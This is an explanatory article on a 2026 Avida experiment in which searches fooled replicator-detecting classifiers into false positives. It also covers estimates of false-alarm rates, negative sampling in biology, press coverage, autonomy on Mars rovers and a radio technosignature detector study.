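The resemblance is clearer in the letters. Each replicator of length 8 contains v, w and x, plus either b, f and g or c, h and r, depending on its family. Those nine letters fill 33 of the 36 positions in the four named endpoints, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Gupta and Adami also plotted how often each letter occurs at each position in all the endpoints and in the real replicators. The endpoints have a narrow pattern that is similar to the replicators' but does not match it. Gupta and Adami conclude that the network has learned "a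 coarse replicator-like motif family" but not the exact combinations that make a program work.

The named strings combine these letters in ways that make no sense as programs. The string nfrwfcgbb has b, f and g from one family and c and r from the other. The instruction to reserve memory appears four times in yvwgwcwwb, and the copy instruction appears four times in vvwcfwvcv. Many of the fooling images of 2014 were similar in that they repeated one telltale feature of an object across the picture without showing the object itself.

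All four strings also lack an instruction that a replicator needs. A program uses v to make a copy of itself and x to split the copy off. The strings therefore cannot be slow replicators that ran out of time in the 2021 search, which removes one possible doubt about their labels. They account for only about 4% of the 1,560 runs, so other endpoints may be subtler. But the three-letter rule, which would get about 99% on the test set, rejects all four, while the network that scored 99.97% classified them as replicators with near-total confidence.

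## Why the detector failed, and how often it would fail by chance

In supplementary experiments, Gupta and Adami varied the network, the type of classifier and the search method, but kept the limit of 300 queries. The percentages they report match whole numbers of searches out of 780 (12.69%, for example, is 99 of 780), so each test probably used 780 searches from each kind of start, as the main experiment did.

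### Four perceptrons and six other classifiers

Gupta and Adami compared the main perceptron with a smaller one, a larger one, and one of the same size that used ReLU instead of GELU. Most reached a mean confidence near 100% both from random strings and from strings of one repeated letter. The large perceptron reached 100% from random strings but only 92.31% from repeated letters.

That figure equals 24/26, which suggests that searches from two of the 26 letters got stuck near zero while all the others reached certainty. If all 30 searches from one letter failed, their 9,000 queries would have covered practically all of the starting string's 225 neighbours, so no single change could have raised the network's confidence in that string. The shortfall probably came from these two starting strings, not from the larger network being better at recognising replicators.

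The next table shows the results for other types of classifier. Confidence is the mean after 300 queries, and the last two columns give the share of runs that ended at a real replicator.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Confidence, single-letter start | Confidence, random start | Replicators, single-letter start | Replicators, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main perceptron | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
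| Logistic regression | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 99.90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer | 99.90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.97% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Boosted trees | 99.94% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 40.8% | 74.5% | 12.7% | 26.0% |

The support vector machine here was linear. Like logistic regression, it computes a weighted sum, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups. Rutter and colleagues used boosted trees to estimate assembly indices.

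Logistic regression is the most informative row. It has one weight for each letter at each position, 234 in all, and scores a string by adding up the nine that apply:

score = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>9</sub>,

where β<sub>0</sub> is a constant and each other β is the weight of the letter at that position. Such a sum cannot express the fact that two instructions work only in combination. Yet it got 99.96% of the test strings right, the same as a network with 280,000 adjustable numbers. A classifier could therefore pass the test by tallying letters, without any grasp of how a program copies itself.

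The formula also explains why the search always succeeded. The highest-scoring string has the best letter at every position, whether or not those nine letters make a working program. The search can improve each position separately, so it cannot get stuck before reaching that string.

### A partial exception

*Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* quotes Adami as saying that "it is just incredibly easy to get AI to misclassify" samples unlike its training examples. This was true of six of the seven classifiers in this experiment, which all reached at least 96% confidence from random starts. The random forest, the type of classifier that the Carnegie group used on ancient rocks, was harder to fool.

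Guided by the forest's confidence, 99 of the 780 searches from single-letter strings and 203 of the 780 from random strings (about one in four) ended at real replicators. Someone who drew 300 strings at random would have about one chance in 500,000 of finding even one replicator. The forest's confidence therefore contained a lot of information about which strings can copy themselves.

The detector was still far from reliable. Even if all 203 replicators scored 100%, the other 577 endpoints from random starts must have averaged about 66% to produce the overall mean of 74.5%. At least 180 of those 577 must have scored above 50%. A user who accepted every endpoint scoring above 50% would have been wrong about at least 47% of them.

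The forest may have done better because a decision tree applies its tests in sequence, so it can require a w in one place and an x in another. In a weighted sum, enough other favourable letters can make up for a missing x. But boosted trees use the same kind of test and did almost as badly as the networks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The search may also partly explain the forest's low confidence. Changing one letter often leaves every tree's vote the same, and the search rejects changes that leave the score unchanged. A search that accepted them might fool the forest more often. It is too early to conclude that forests trained on chemical data are safe, especially since those were trained on a few hundred samples and this one on 57,872.

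Accuracy on the test set did not predict any of these differences. The transformer and the random forest each made about seven mistakes in 7,236, but searches raised the transformer's confidence to certainty every time.

### Five ways to search

Gupta and Adami also kept the main perceptron and changed the search method. A random walk accepts every change, regardless of its effect on the perceptron's confidence. Stochastic hill climbing accepts changes that raise the confidence and some that lower it, but is less likely to accept a large drop than a small one. The other two methods keep a population of 30 strings for ten generations. Truncation selection breeds only from the strings with the highest confidence, while tournament selection picks small groups at random and breeds from the best in each.

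| Search method | Confidence, single-letter start | Confidence, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy hill climbing | 100% | 100% |
| Truncation selection | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Tournament selection | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Stochastic hill climbing | 47.0% | 43.1% |
| Random walk | 28.7% | 19.3% |

These figures are averages of the highest confidence found in each run. None of the highest-scoring strings was a replicator. The methods that selected most strictly for confidence reached the highest values. Stochastic hill climbing probably did poorly because the first gains are tiny, and a rule that accepts losses of that size undoes early progress about as easily as it makes it.

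The random walk is the most useful comparison for life detection, because nature doesn't consult a classifier when it makes a rock.

### Would a detector meet a false positive by chance?

The searches show that false positives exist, but not how likely a detector is to meet one when nobody is trying to fool it. In Smith's news release, Adami argues that because so many sequences could fool the network, "the likelihood of encountering such a sequence is substantial". But a large number of such sequences does not make an encounter likely if far more sequences would not fool it.

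The following estimates are not Gupta and Adami's, but they use the counts from the experiment. The main perceptron's two mistakes among 3,618 test non-replicators amount to a false positive rate of 0.055%. Since those strings were a random sample of all non-replicators, the same rate should apply to the rest:

0.00055 × 5.43 trillion ≈ 3 billion false positives.

The network is 99.97% accurate on a balanced test, but there are only 36,171 replicators of this length. Anyone who drew 9-mers at random and investigated each one that the network classified as a replicator would therefore find about 83,000 false positives for every real replicator.

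This estimate is based on only two errors, so the 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 0.007% to 0.2%. That would produce 360 million to 11 billion false positives, or 10,000 to 300,000 for each replicator. The figure of 83,000 could easily be several times too high or too low, but the conclusion is the same anywhere in the range.

A perfect test score would not have helped much. With no errors in 3,618 non-replicators, the false-positive rate could still have been as high as 0.08%, enough for 4.5 billion false positives. For half of the network's positive labels to be correct, the rate would have to be about seven in a billion. Showing that it was that low would require testing about 450 million random non-replicators without an error. A computer could do this with nine-letter strings, but chemists could not assemble that many lifeless samples.

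The picture changes if one asks about a single sample. A random string has a 0.055% chance of fooling the network, which is hardly "substantial". In 300 independent draws, the chance of meeting at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.00055)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 15%.

(The 95% range for the rate would put it anywhere from 2% to 45%.) The random walks provide a check on this. In a walk that starts at a random string, each string along the way is equally likely to be any of the 5.43 trillion, although neighbouring strings resemble each other. The best confidence in each walk averaged 19.3%. This figure averages confidences instead of counting the walks that met a false positive, but the two figures are close. The detector scored about 234,000 strings across the 780 walks, so their result supports the estimated error rate better than two mistakes alone could.

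Walks from single-letter strings reached 28.7%, but those strings started with an average confidence of 13.75%. Adding the chances of an ordinary walk to that starting confidence gives about 30%, so the starting strings account for the whole difference from ordinary walks.

The network may also assign lower confidence to chance errors than to errors found by a search. Its average penalty of 0.00088 adds up to about 6.4 over the 7,236 test strings. Two false positives with a confidence of 0.99 would have contributed 9.2 alone, so at least one of the two actual false positives must have scored below 0.99. A stricter threshold might therefore remove some chance errors, but not the spoofed sequences.

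Adami's claim is therefore too strong when applied to one sample, or even a few dozen, but it is much better founded as a warning about positive results. When life is as rare as replicators are among random strings, a false alarm can be unlikely on any one sample and still be by far the most likely explanation for a positive label.

All of this assumes that samples are drawn evenly from all possible strings. Adami and LaBar asked how local conditions could raise the odds of a replicator arising by chance, and conditions that favour replicators may well favour impostors too. Suppose a digital world supplied only the nine letters typical of replicators (b, c, f, g, h, r, v, w and x). An even draw from all 26 letters produces a string made only of those nine about once in 14,000 attempts, but in this world every string would be made of them. Replicators would probably be more common there, and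 so would strings like the spoofed ones. We cannot tell from the 0.055% rate which would increase more.

Not knowing the false-positive rate can be a bigger problem than having a high one. Kipping calculates that a survey of 25 planets could yield strong evidence of life even if lifeless processes imitated life on 87% of lifeless planets, provided that researchers knew this rate exactly and enough of the 25 tested positive. If they did not know the rate, he calculates that they would need about 10,000 planets. Researchers can measure the rate in Avida for any supply of strings they choose, but they would not know the supply on another planet.

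### Unfamiliar strings or a coarse rule?

Gupta and Adami attribute the failure to out-of-distribution samples, meaning that the search led to strings unlike any in the network's training data. The single-letter strings are the best evidence for this. They were certainly unlike the training data, and before any search began, the network scored them much higher on average than random strings. Being unlike the training data seems to have been enough by itself to cause errors on some of them.

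The evidence would be more convincing if the scores of the individual letters were known. According to C G and colleagues' instruction list, a program of nine k's shifts the bits of a number nine times, and one of nine w's reserves memory nine times. Neither can copy itself. But every replicator of length 8 contains w, so a network that had learned to look for w in certain positions would find it in every one of those positions in a string of nine w's. If the high scores belong to letters such as w, v and g, the network was applying a crude rule about replicators. High scores for letters such as k and m would instead mean that its output was arbitrary for strings unlike those it had learned from.

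The rival explanation is that the network learned a crude rule because a crude rule was enough to classify its training examples. Gupta and Adami come close to this in their remark about a coarse motif. On this account, the problem is the choice of non-replicators. Random 9-mers are usually nothing like replicators, so a classifier learns very little from them about why a promising string fails to replicate.

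The training set must have contained hardly any near-misses. Each replicator has 225 neighbours that differ by one letter, so at most 8.1 million strings, or about 0.00015% of all 9-mers, are that close to a replicator. The expected number among the 28,936 random non-replicators in the training set is about 0.04, so there was probably none. At a distance of two letters, the expected number is about four at most. C G and Adami found that most single-letter changes break a replicator, yet the network was trained on thousands of working programs and almost certainly none that a single wrong letter had broken.

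Most of the spoofed sequences were three or four letters away from a replicator, so distance is not the only thing that matters. Which letters they contain may matter more. In each of the four endpoints that Gupta and Adami name, at least eight of the nine letters belong to the set typical of replicators. Only about 0.13% of random strings meet that condition. At that rate, the training set would have contained about 37 such non-replicators and the test set about five. A classifier could label all five as replicators, get everything else right and still score 99.93%.

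The success of logistic regression fits this explanation well, since it shows that crude rules were enough. The random walk fits too, because it reached false positives about as often as the ordinary test errors would predict. Explaining the walks from random strings doesn't require assuming that the detector is especially error-prone on unfamiliar inputs.

Calling the spoofed sequences out-of-distribution is also questionable. Gupta and Adami drew their non-replicators evenly from all 9-mers, so yvwgwcwwb was as likely to be in the training set as any other non-replicator. It was unlike the examples drawn, but it came from the same source. A lifeless rock from an unexplored planet would come from a source nobody had sampled. If the network failed because its training set covered too few of the possible sequences, better-chosen examples might fix the problem, and the experiment would be weaker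 evidence about wholly new kinds of input.

The two explanations are compatible, since the network could have learned a crude rule from easy examples and then applied it, with growing confidence, to strings where it no longer worked. On the evidence so far, the choice of non-replicators seems to explain more of the result. It accounts for the letters in the spoofed sequences and for the high test scores, while either explanation could account for the high scores of some single-letter strings.

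### The same problem in biology

Biologists who train classifiers on DNA and proteins often face a similar choice of negative examples, because databases rarely record sequences that lack the function being studied. Tourne, De Waele and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in *How negative sampling shapes the performance of transcription factor binding site prediction*. They trained networks to recognise the stretches of DNA where particular proteins attach, using five kinds of negative example. They tested each network first on more examples of the kind it was trained on, then on realistic negatives, which were stretches the protein could have reached but did not bind.

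The scores below give the chance that a network ranks a real binding site above a negative example, so guessing would score 50%.

| Negative examples used in training | Score on the same kind | Score on realistic negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Binding sites with their letters shuffled | over 94% | 63% |
| The same, with the frequencies of letter pairs preserved | 86% | 76% |
| Similar stretches from elsewhere in the genome | over 89% | 86% |
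| Stretches next to the binding sites | 82% | 82% |
| Binding sites of other proteins in the same cells | 77% | 78% |

The networks that scored best on their own test did worst on realistic negative examples. Tourne and colleagues conclude that these networks had learned to distinguish real DNA from shuffled DNA, which is much easier than recognising binding sites. Easy negative examples can therefore produce this kind of failure even when, as here, nobody searches for inputs that fool the network.

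*PepBenchmark* (2026) warns of the same shortcut in classifiers for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. When the negative examples are random sequences, a model can learn to tell peptides from random sequences instead of learning the property it is supposed to predict. *DUET*, a system that predicts which targets an immune cell's receptor will recognise, scored 0.89 on one database with random negatives and 0.76 with look-alikes. On a second database its score fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

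These studies show that easy negatives can inflate test scores. Training a classifier on near-misses may teach it to reject them, and *OmegAMP* (Soares, Hetzel and colleagues, 2025) had considerable success with this approach for peptides that kill microbes. Its boosted trees learned from tested peptides and three kinds of artificial negative: random sequences, active peptides with their letters shuffled, and active peptides with five letters replaced. The researchers then tested the classifier on a kind of near-miss absent from its training, made by five insertions or deletions of letters in active peptides. It wrongly accepted 0.5% of these, whereas eight other models accepted 31% to 99%.

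Despite this improvement, the classifier recognised only 43.5% of the active peptides, while most of the other models recognised more than 80%. Soares and colleagues also assumed that their artificial near-misses were inactive, although they accept that a few might be active. Some of the classifier's apparent gain in caution could therefore come from learning to reject peptides that work.

Adding near-misses was less successful in *BRIDGE* (2026), a gene-regulation study of a program that scores which sets of genes jointly control another gene. In the program's normal training, near-misses made up 20% of the negative examples at the start and 80% later. Raising those shares to 80% and 100% did not consistently improve the results. The extra near-misses may have helped with small sets of genes, but they did not reliably help with larger ones. This is only weak evidence against using near-misses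 at all, because the normal training also used many of them. But it suggests that adding more may not be enough when the right answer depends on a combination of many parts, as it does with self-copying.

### An experiment that would help to decide

Avida is better suited to settling the question than any of these biological datasets, because the complete list of replicators gives the correct label for every string. Millions of strings are one or two letters away from a training replicator. Researchers could replace some of the random non-replicators with these strings, retrain the same perceptron and repeat the 1,560 searches.

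If the coarse-rule explanation is right, many more of the searches should end at real replicators, or at strings the network no longer scores highly. If the network instead assigns very high confidence to stranger strings, with few of the usual letters, that would support the out-of-distribution explanation. Gupta and colleagues got only partial resistance when they retrained image classifiers on fooling images, but those images came from earlier attacks and were not near-misses of real photographs.

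No one appears to have published this experiment as of early December 2026. Gupta told Smith that the next step is to retrain the model with real-world data and see how easy it is to deceive. That would address the doubt about whether digital organisms can stand in for chemistry. But there is no complete list of what is alive in a real sample, so it would be harder to determine why a classifier failed.

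Retraining could also lower the false positive rate without making the network useful as a detector. A rate of 0.5%, which was a large improvement for peptides, would be nine times the Avida network's current rate on random strings. Even if training on near-misses cut the Avida rate a thousandfold, false positives would still outnumber replicators by about 83 to one.

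## July to September 2026: press reports and what the result means for space missions

Gupta and Adami's paper had been public since April, but it became news only after Michigan State publicised it. Smith's release appeared first on the website of the university's ecology and evolution programme. The main university site reprinted it on 14 July, about a week after the story began circulating. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included the story in its public monitor of AI incidents as *AI Systems Easily Fooled Into False Alien Life Detections* (2026), dated 6 July. Popular Science published its article on 7 July and Universe Today on 14 July. Space.com published an interview with Adami, *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, on 19 July. A June draft of the ALIFE 2026 programme listed the talk for 17 August, in a session called "What is Life?"

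### What the reports got wrong

Every input to the detector was a string of nine Avida instructions, although the Popular Science headline, "AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life", suggests tests on many kinds of non-living material. Universe Today called the strings "molecules", perhaps because Gupta and Adami describe them in their introduction as standing for "a potential biomarker molecule".

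The OECD entry, which an AI wrote, describes the network as one "used to identify life signatures in scientific data". But Gupta and Adami built it for the experiment and it scored only Avida strings, so no working life detector failed. The entry classifies the story as a hazard rather than an incident because the study was a simulation and caused no harm.

Press reports distorted the figure of 150 more than any other detail. It is the number of queries to the network, only about 15 of which led to a change in the string. Popular Science turned it into "150 tiny shifts" in the code. By late September, RBC-Ukraine had run the headline *How 150 lines of code tricked AI into discovering alien life*, although the programs were nine instructions long. RBC-Ukraine also altered Adami's statement to Smith that a vast number of sequences could fool the network. It wrote that the number of combinations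 is enormous "in the real world" and that the chance of meeting a false biosignature is "extremely high", neither of which the experiment measured.

Some press reports also made smaller errors. Universe Today and the TechRadar article *Scientists say AI is falling for 'alien hoaxes' too easily* both gave the network's accuracy as 99.7%, which would mean about 22 mistakes on the test set instead of the actual two. The Space.com article described the living and non-living programs as having "very similar coding", but most of the non-living examples were random strings that looked nothing like replicators.

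TechRadar was otherwise the most careful of these outlets. It reported that the tests took place in a simulation, without real data, and that the researchers were deliberately looking for errors.

### "A very serious vulnerability"

Popular Science printed this phrase directly under its headline. The article also joined it to another of Adami's remarks, that AI "can see a pattern and completely misclassify it", as if he had said both together. Combined, the two remarks read like a judgment of AI detectors in general.

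In Smith's release, the two remarks are several paragraphs apart. Between them, Adami says that the finding does not make such methods futile, but that users need an independent way to check the results. The release then gives a hypothetical example where that check is missing, in which an AI-powered sensor on a Mars rover has to assess possible signs of life before any samples return to Earth. Adami says of this case, "It's a very serious vulnerability."

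In one version of the abstract, Gupta and Adami write that using AI for life detection is "bound to yield significant false positives". Universe Today quoted a version with "likely to yield" instead. This milder wording is probably the later one, since Universe Today's article came out three weeks after the June revision. The milder wording is also closer to Gupta and Adami's caveat that, for detectors of chemical data, the study "can only suggest a vulnerability".

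Adami went further in the Space.com interview, saying that if a mission carried an AI to analyse mass spectrometry samples, there was "a very great chance" that it could return a positive result for something unrelated to life. This is ambiguous, because *could* may mean only that a false alarm is possible. Most readers will have taken him to mean that false alarms are probable, which the experiment does not support without several further assumptions about chemistry and instruments.

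### Strings and spectra

Avida can run any string of nine letters as a program, so a search through the strings always finds something that could exist. A spectrum, however, is a measurement of a sample, and most conceivable spectra match no real sample. The Carnegie group's random forest for ancient rocks used 8,149 features. A program that changed them one at a time would soon produce combinations that no mixture of chemicals could give, because a single compound affects many features at once. To cause a false positive on a rover, some lifeless process would have to make a real sample with the misleading spectrum.

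The two kinds of classifier also assess different properties. The Avida network had to assess the exact order of the instructions, because one wrong instruction usually stops a replicator from working. The Carnegie instrument breaks long molecules apart, which destroys most of the information about the order of their units. Its classifier estimates a mixture's origin, which stays the same if the amount of one compound differs slightly. Near-misses may therefore be less of a problem in chemistry than in Avida.

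Anyone with the software can check whether a string copies itself. In chemistry, however, living and lifeless processes can leave behind the same minerals or molecules, as with the vivianite at Cheyava Falls, and no classifier can separate two samples that produce identical data.

Gupta and Adami add in a footnote that all the methods they have tested "that rely on fitting a probability distribution" can be spoofed. They attach the footnote to a sentence about the Carnegie random forest, which they did not test. They trained their own random forest on Avida strings, and it was the hardest of their seven classifiers to fool.

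### Samples that come in families

The result could matter on Mars even though nobody designs rocks to fool a classifier. The Avida network gave a false positive on only about one in 1,800 random strings, but planetary samples are not independent random draws. Rocks from one landing site tend to share a history. If the lifeless chemistry there happens to produce a mixture that fools the detector, sample after sample may test positive, and the repetition would look like confirmation. Otherwise, the rover could work for years without a false alarm.

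The Carnegie data contain a hint of this clustering. Three of the five confident false positives from one random forest were meteorites that had been through violent impacts. Three samples are too few to confirm the pattern, but an average error rate could be a poor guide to how often a rover's readings would be misclassified in one place.

### Is alien material always unfamiliar?

Gupta and Adami's argument depends on extraterrestrial samples being "very likely out of the distribution" of samples from Earth. But Live Science's *Scientists created AI that could detect alien life* listed meteorites among the training samples for the first Carnegie chemical classifier, and the later collection included 42 meteorites, at least one of them from Mars. Meteorites land on Mars too, so some of the organic matter there should resemble these samples. No laboratory, however, has mud from a Martian lake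 bed or ice from Europa to train a classifier on.

A sample unlike anything in the training set does not always produce a false positive. Strings of one repeated letter were unfamiliar to the Avida network, but their average confidence score before any search was only 0.1375. With that average, at most seven of the 26 strings could have scored above 0.5, so the network correctly rejected at least 19.

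The Carnegie random-forest models erred in different directions on unfamiliar material. The one trained on modern organisms missed most of the fossil plants, while the one trained on shales and cherts classified every rock of unknown origin as biotic, which may or may not be correct. The direction of error depends on the rule the classifier learned. The claim that such classifiers are "bound to yield significant false positives" therefore doesn't follow from unfamiliarity alone. It would need evidence that chemical classifiers tend to mistake unfamiliar lifeless samples for life.

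### Would more features make matters worse?

An Avida string has nine positions, and each picture in the earlier spoofing experiments had 150,528 numbers. Gupta and Adami expect that as the number of features grows, high-scoring fakes will be less like real examples and will vastly outnumber them. The two experiments fit this expectation, since the spoofed strings were mostly three or four letters away from a replicator, while the spoofed pictures did not look like anything recognisable. This is weak evidence, because pictures and programs differ in many other ways.

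A detector on another planet receives only the inputs that the planet's chemistry can produce. Recording more features of each sample enormously increases the number of possible inputs, but it doesn't necessarily increase the variety of inputs the detector receives.

Avida is also a reason for caution about the ratio of impostors to real replicators, because its replicators become more common as strings get longer. They make up 4.4 in a billion strings of length 8 and 6.7 in a billion of length 9, and Adami and LaBar found 58 when they tested a billion random strings of length 15. The share of impostors may grow even faster, but nobody seems to have measured it.

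The measurement looks feasible. Researchers could breed a large set of replicators of length 15, train a classifier on them and repeat the searches. They could check the results without a complete list of replicators by running each final string in Avida to see whether it copied itself. But without the list, they could not be sure how far each impostor was from the nearest replicator.

### Picking the most striking sample

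Suppose a mission tests many samples and its scientists report the one with the highest score. This is also a kind of search, although nobody is trying to fool the detector, because the chance of at least one false positive grows with every sample tested. For the Avida network, that chance reaches one half at about 1,260 random strings. For chemical detectors it could happen much sooner. The Carnegie forest that included coal and fossil wood labelled 8 of 77 abiotic samples as biotic by simple majority. At that rate, a rover that tested 25 lifeless samples would have a 94% chance of at least one positive. If the team ignored scores below 0.60, only one of the 77 would count, and the chance would drop to about 28%. (Both figures assume that the planet's samples are independent of one another and resemble the meteorites and synthetic mixtures in the collection.)

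Screening is still much weaker than the hill climbing that fooled the Avida network, because it can only choose among the samples that turn up, while each step of hill climbing builds on the last success. Screening resembles the random walk in Gupta and Adami's supplementary experiments, which in effect picked the best of about 300 unguided tries and did far worse than hill climbing.

A rover could blur this distinction if it used the classifier's score to decide where to go next. It might score several rocks, drive towards those with the highest scores and sample again, which would be a form of hill climbing. The terrain would limit how high a score it could reach, but the rover would end up with samples that suited the classifier's rule, whether or not that rule was correct. Scharf describes proposals for spacecraft that change their plans in response to new data, although he does not suggest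 steering by a single score.

### What spacecraft software decides today

Software on Mars rovers already chooses some of what their instruments examine. AEGIS, short for Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science, finds rocks in a rover's pictures and selects targets using criteria that mission scientists set beforehand. NASA JPL lists its first use on the Opportunity rover in 2010, routine use on Curiosity since 2016 and use on Perseverance since 2022. On Curiosity, it aims a laser that vaporises a little of the rock so that an instrument can measure the rock's composition. According to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016), scientists still chose most of the targets.

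AEGIS saves time because the rover usually has to wait until the next day to measure a target chosen by people. In *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks*, Roger Wiens, who led the team for Perseverance's laser instrument, explains that early results let scientists notice an unusual composition before the rover drives on. This has happened on Curiosity, where the science team followed up an AEGIS target that had the highest chlorine concentration the instrument had ever measured.

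Perseverance also carries PIXL, an instrument that identifies minerals with X-rays. NASA JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science* describes how PIXL's software scans a rock and picks out minerals that deserve a longer look, without contacting Earth. Abigail Allwood, who leads the PIXL team, told NASA that this lets the instrument "reach a conclusion without humans examining the data". That conclusion is about where to take a longer measurement, which makes PIXL different from the unattended sensor in Adami's example. PIXL's developers also derived most of the software's rules from measurements the instrument had already made on Mars, so its inputs are much more familiar than a first sample from a new world would be.

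NASA has also used newer kinds of AI to navigate on Mars. In December 2025, Perseverance completed two drives along routes that generative AI had planned, as NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports.

None of these systems decides whether a rock contains evidence of life. Scientists studied the Cheyava Falls data for a year before NASA announced a potential biosignature, and they still did not claim to have found life. Such caution is normal in the field. Marié (2026), in *The Hidden Presence*, writes that scientists are deeply afraid of announcing a discovery that isn't there. IBTimes UK's *The False Negative Trap* reports that the researcher ten Kate and her co-authors criticise this approach, arguing that missions test every ambiguous reading against non-biological explanations and pay too little attention to life they might miss. A mission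 team that worked this way would be very unlikely to announce life on the basis of a high classifier score.

Human review has limits too. Human researchers announced phosphine on Venus in 2020, and Bibas and Vidal (2026) still treat that claim as highly uncertain in *Managing Uncertainty in Life Detection*.

Smith writes that "AI-powered sensors" will analyse samples on future missions, and Universe Today writes that AI will be "handed the job" of detecting life. Neither names a mission in which software would make the final decision. The case for giving software more authority is strongest in the outer solar system, where signals take longest to arrive. Scharf thinks that doing research without waiting for human input could prove important there, and he cites studies of systems that would analyse data in real time and, in effect, draw scientific conclusions.

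Such software is more likely to be used to choose which samples to examine and which data to send to Earth. A false positive would then waste time and perhaps some of a limited supply of samples, but people on Earth could still check the data and reject the result. A false negative may be harder to correct, because the spacecraft may move on or discard the data before anyone sees it.

The strongest check on a positive result from Mars would be to study the rock in laboratories on Earth. Mars Daily's *AI Enhancements Drive Mars Rover Discoveries* explains that scientists use data from PIXL and other instruments to decide when Perseverance should drill a core, and that the rover seals the cores in tubes for a possible return. That return is far from assured. Science News (2026) reported in its July issue that NASA's shifting priorities were leaving the future of the search for Martian life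 uncertain. If the cores stay on Mars, scientists will have to judge them from the rover's measurements alone.

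## Late 2026: false alarms in real radio data and proposed remedies

Nobody has yet sent a classifier to another planet to decide whether a sample contains signs of life, so the false-alarm rate in use is unknown. Radio astronomers have more experience with false alarms. Their searches for technosignatures, or signs of alien technology, collect far more candidate signals than people can inspect. One survey of 1,327 stars produced 51 million signals above its threshold. Conventional software reduced these to 6,154 groups. Astronomers checked the groups by hand and confirmed none as a signal from another star.

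Some teams now use neural networks for part of this sorting. In October 2026 Imran, an independent researcher, tested one such network on recordings from the Green Bank radio telescope in West Virginia. In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, Imran (2026) found that the network flagged one kind of interference from Earth about as often as it detected the signals it was trained to find.

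### What the network looks for

The recordings came from Breakthrough Listen, a large search for signals from other civilisations, which released them for a public competition in 2021. Each sample is a set of six pictures showing radio signal strength by frequency and time. The telescope alternates between pointing at a star, for three "on" pictures, and pointing away from it, for the other three. A transmitter near the star should appear only in the "on" pictures, whereas interference from Earth can appear in all six. The organisers added artificial signals to some samples, such as narrow lines that drift slowly in frequency.

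Imran trained a network based on a publicly shared competition entry, and it took only the three "on" pictures as input. Breakthrough Listen does not use this network in its own searches, and at least one earlier machine-learning search used all six pictures. Imran set the decision threshold so that 1% of the signal-free validation samples would pass. At that threshold, the network detected the signal in 663 of the 1,200 validation samples that contained one (55%).

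Imran then took 300 signal-free recordings and added simulated signals of ten shapes at five levels of brightness to make 15,000 test samples. Five shapes represented alien transmitters and appeared only in the "on" pictures. The other five represented interference and appeared in all six pictures. In the table, a channel is one of the 256 narrow slices of frequency in each picture.

| Simulated signal | Source | Highest share flagged at any brightness | Share flagged at the greatest brightness |
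|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped line | Star | 90% | 90% |
| Smoothly curving line | Star | 53% | 2% |
| Straight line drifting 60 channels | Star | 41% | 2% |
| Pulsed line | Star | about 1% | about 1% |
| Sweeping burst | Star | about 1% | about 1% |
| Straight line drifting 45 channels | Earth | 63% | 2% |
| Four other kinds of interference | Earth | about 1% | about 1% |

The network detected 59% of faint lines of the kind it was trained on, but only 9% of the brightest ones. This drop may be partly an artefact of the test. The competition's organisers had rescaled each sample after adding a signal, and Imran did not, so the bright lines may have been unlike anything in the training data. Imran also trained the network only once, and another training run might produce different errors.

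Imran tried to restore the missing comparison with a filter. It averaged each channel's brightness over the three "on" pictures, subtracted the same average for the "off" pictures, and discarded any detection that showed too small a difference. False alarms from the 45-channel line fell from 63% to 0.7%, but the filter also discarded almost all the detected alien signals, because a drifting line spends so little time in each channel that averaging almost erases it. Imran had set the cut-off so that 1% of empty recordings would pass. Only 1.4% of the detected alien signals and 1.2% of the detected interference passed, so the filter was rejecting nearly everything, regardless of content. A comparison that followed each line as it drifted might work better, but Imran did not test one.

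### Errors that nobody searched for

Gupta and Adami's searches showed that the Avida network had false positives but did not measure how common they were. Imran chose the shapes in advance and never adjusted them to suit the network, so the results are error rates for particular kinds of input. The 63% doesn't mean that most of the network's detections would be false, because that depends on how often faint interference of this shape reaches the telescope. The interference was also simulated, although it was added to real backgrounds. With nothing added, the network flagged four of the 300 backgrounds, about as many as the threshold allowed.

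The false alarms also scored lower than the spoofed Avida strings, whose scores ended near 1. The twelve highest-scoring false alarms from the faint 45-channel line averaged 0.71, about the same as the 0.70 average for the twelve highest-scoring detections of the curving alien signal at the same brightness. A stricter threshold would therefore remove alien signals along with the interference.

This network can barely distinguish a line from Earth that drifts 45 channels from a line from a star that drifts 60, because it never receives the three pictures that would separate them. The interference seems to have caused false positives because it resembled the training data, not because it was out of distribution. Pulses, bursts and other shapes that were probably less familiar hardly ever triggered the network. Imran assumed that these shapes were missing from the training data but did not check.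 Gupta and Adami expect unfamiliar samples to produce false positives, but here the network mostly missed them.

### Scharf's reply

Caleb Scharf, an astrobiologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a remedy for unfamiliar samples in an interview with Keith Cooper for *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* He called the Avida study astute and said it raised the question of "what do we do with the unknown unknowns?" The Avida network had to label every string as a replicator or non-replicator. Scharf suggested that a detector should also be able to classify a sample as unknown and to "notice situations where things look askew".

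He did not say which methods his team is testing. The main candidates are rejection, in which the classifier gives no label; novelty detection, in which a separate program measures how unusual an input is; and conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one.

### Declining to name a molecule

A developer can train a classifier with an extra "unknown" category, but a similar category for images designed to fool image classifiers protected them only inconsistently. Alternatively, the classifier can decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When should we trust the annotation?*, using a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments.

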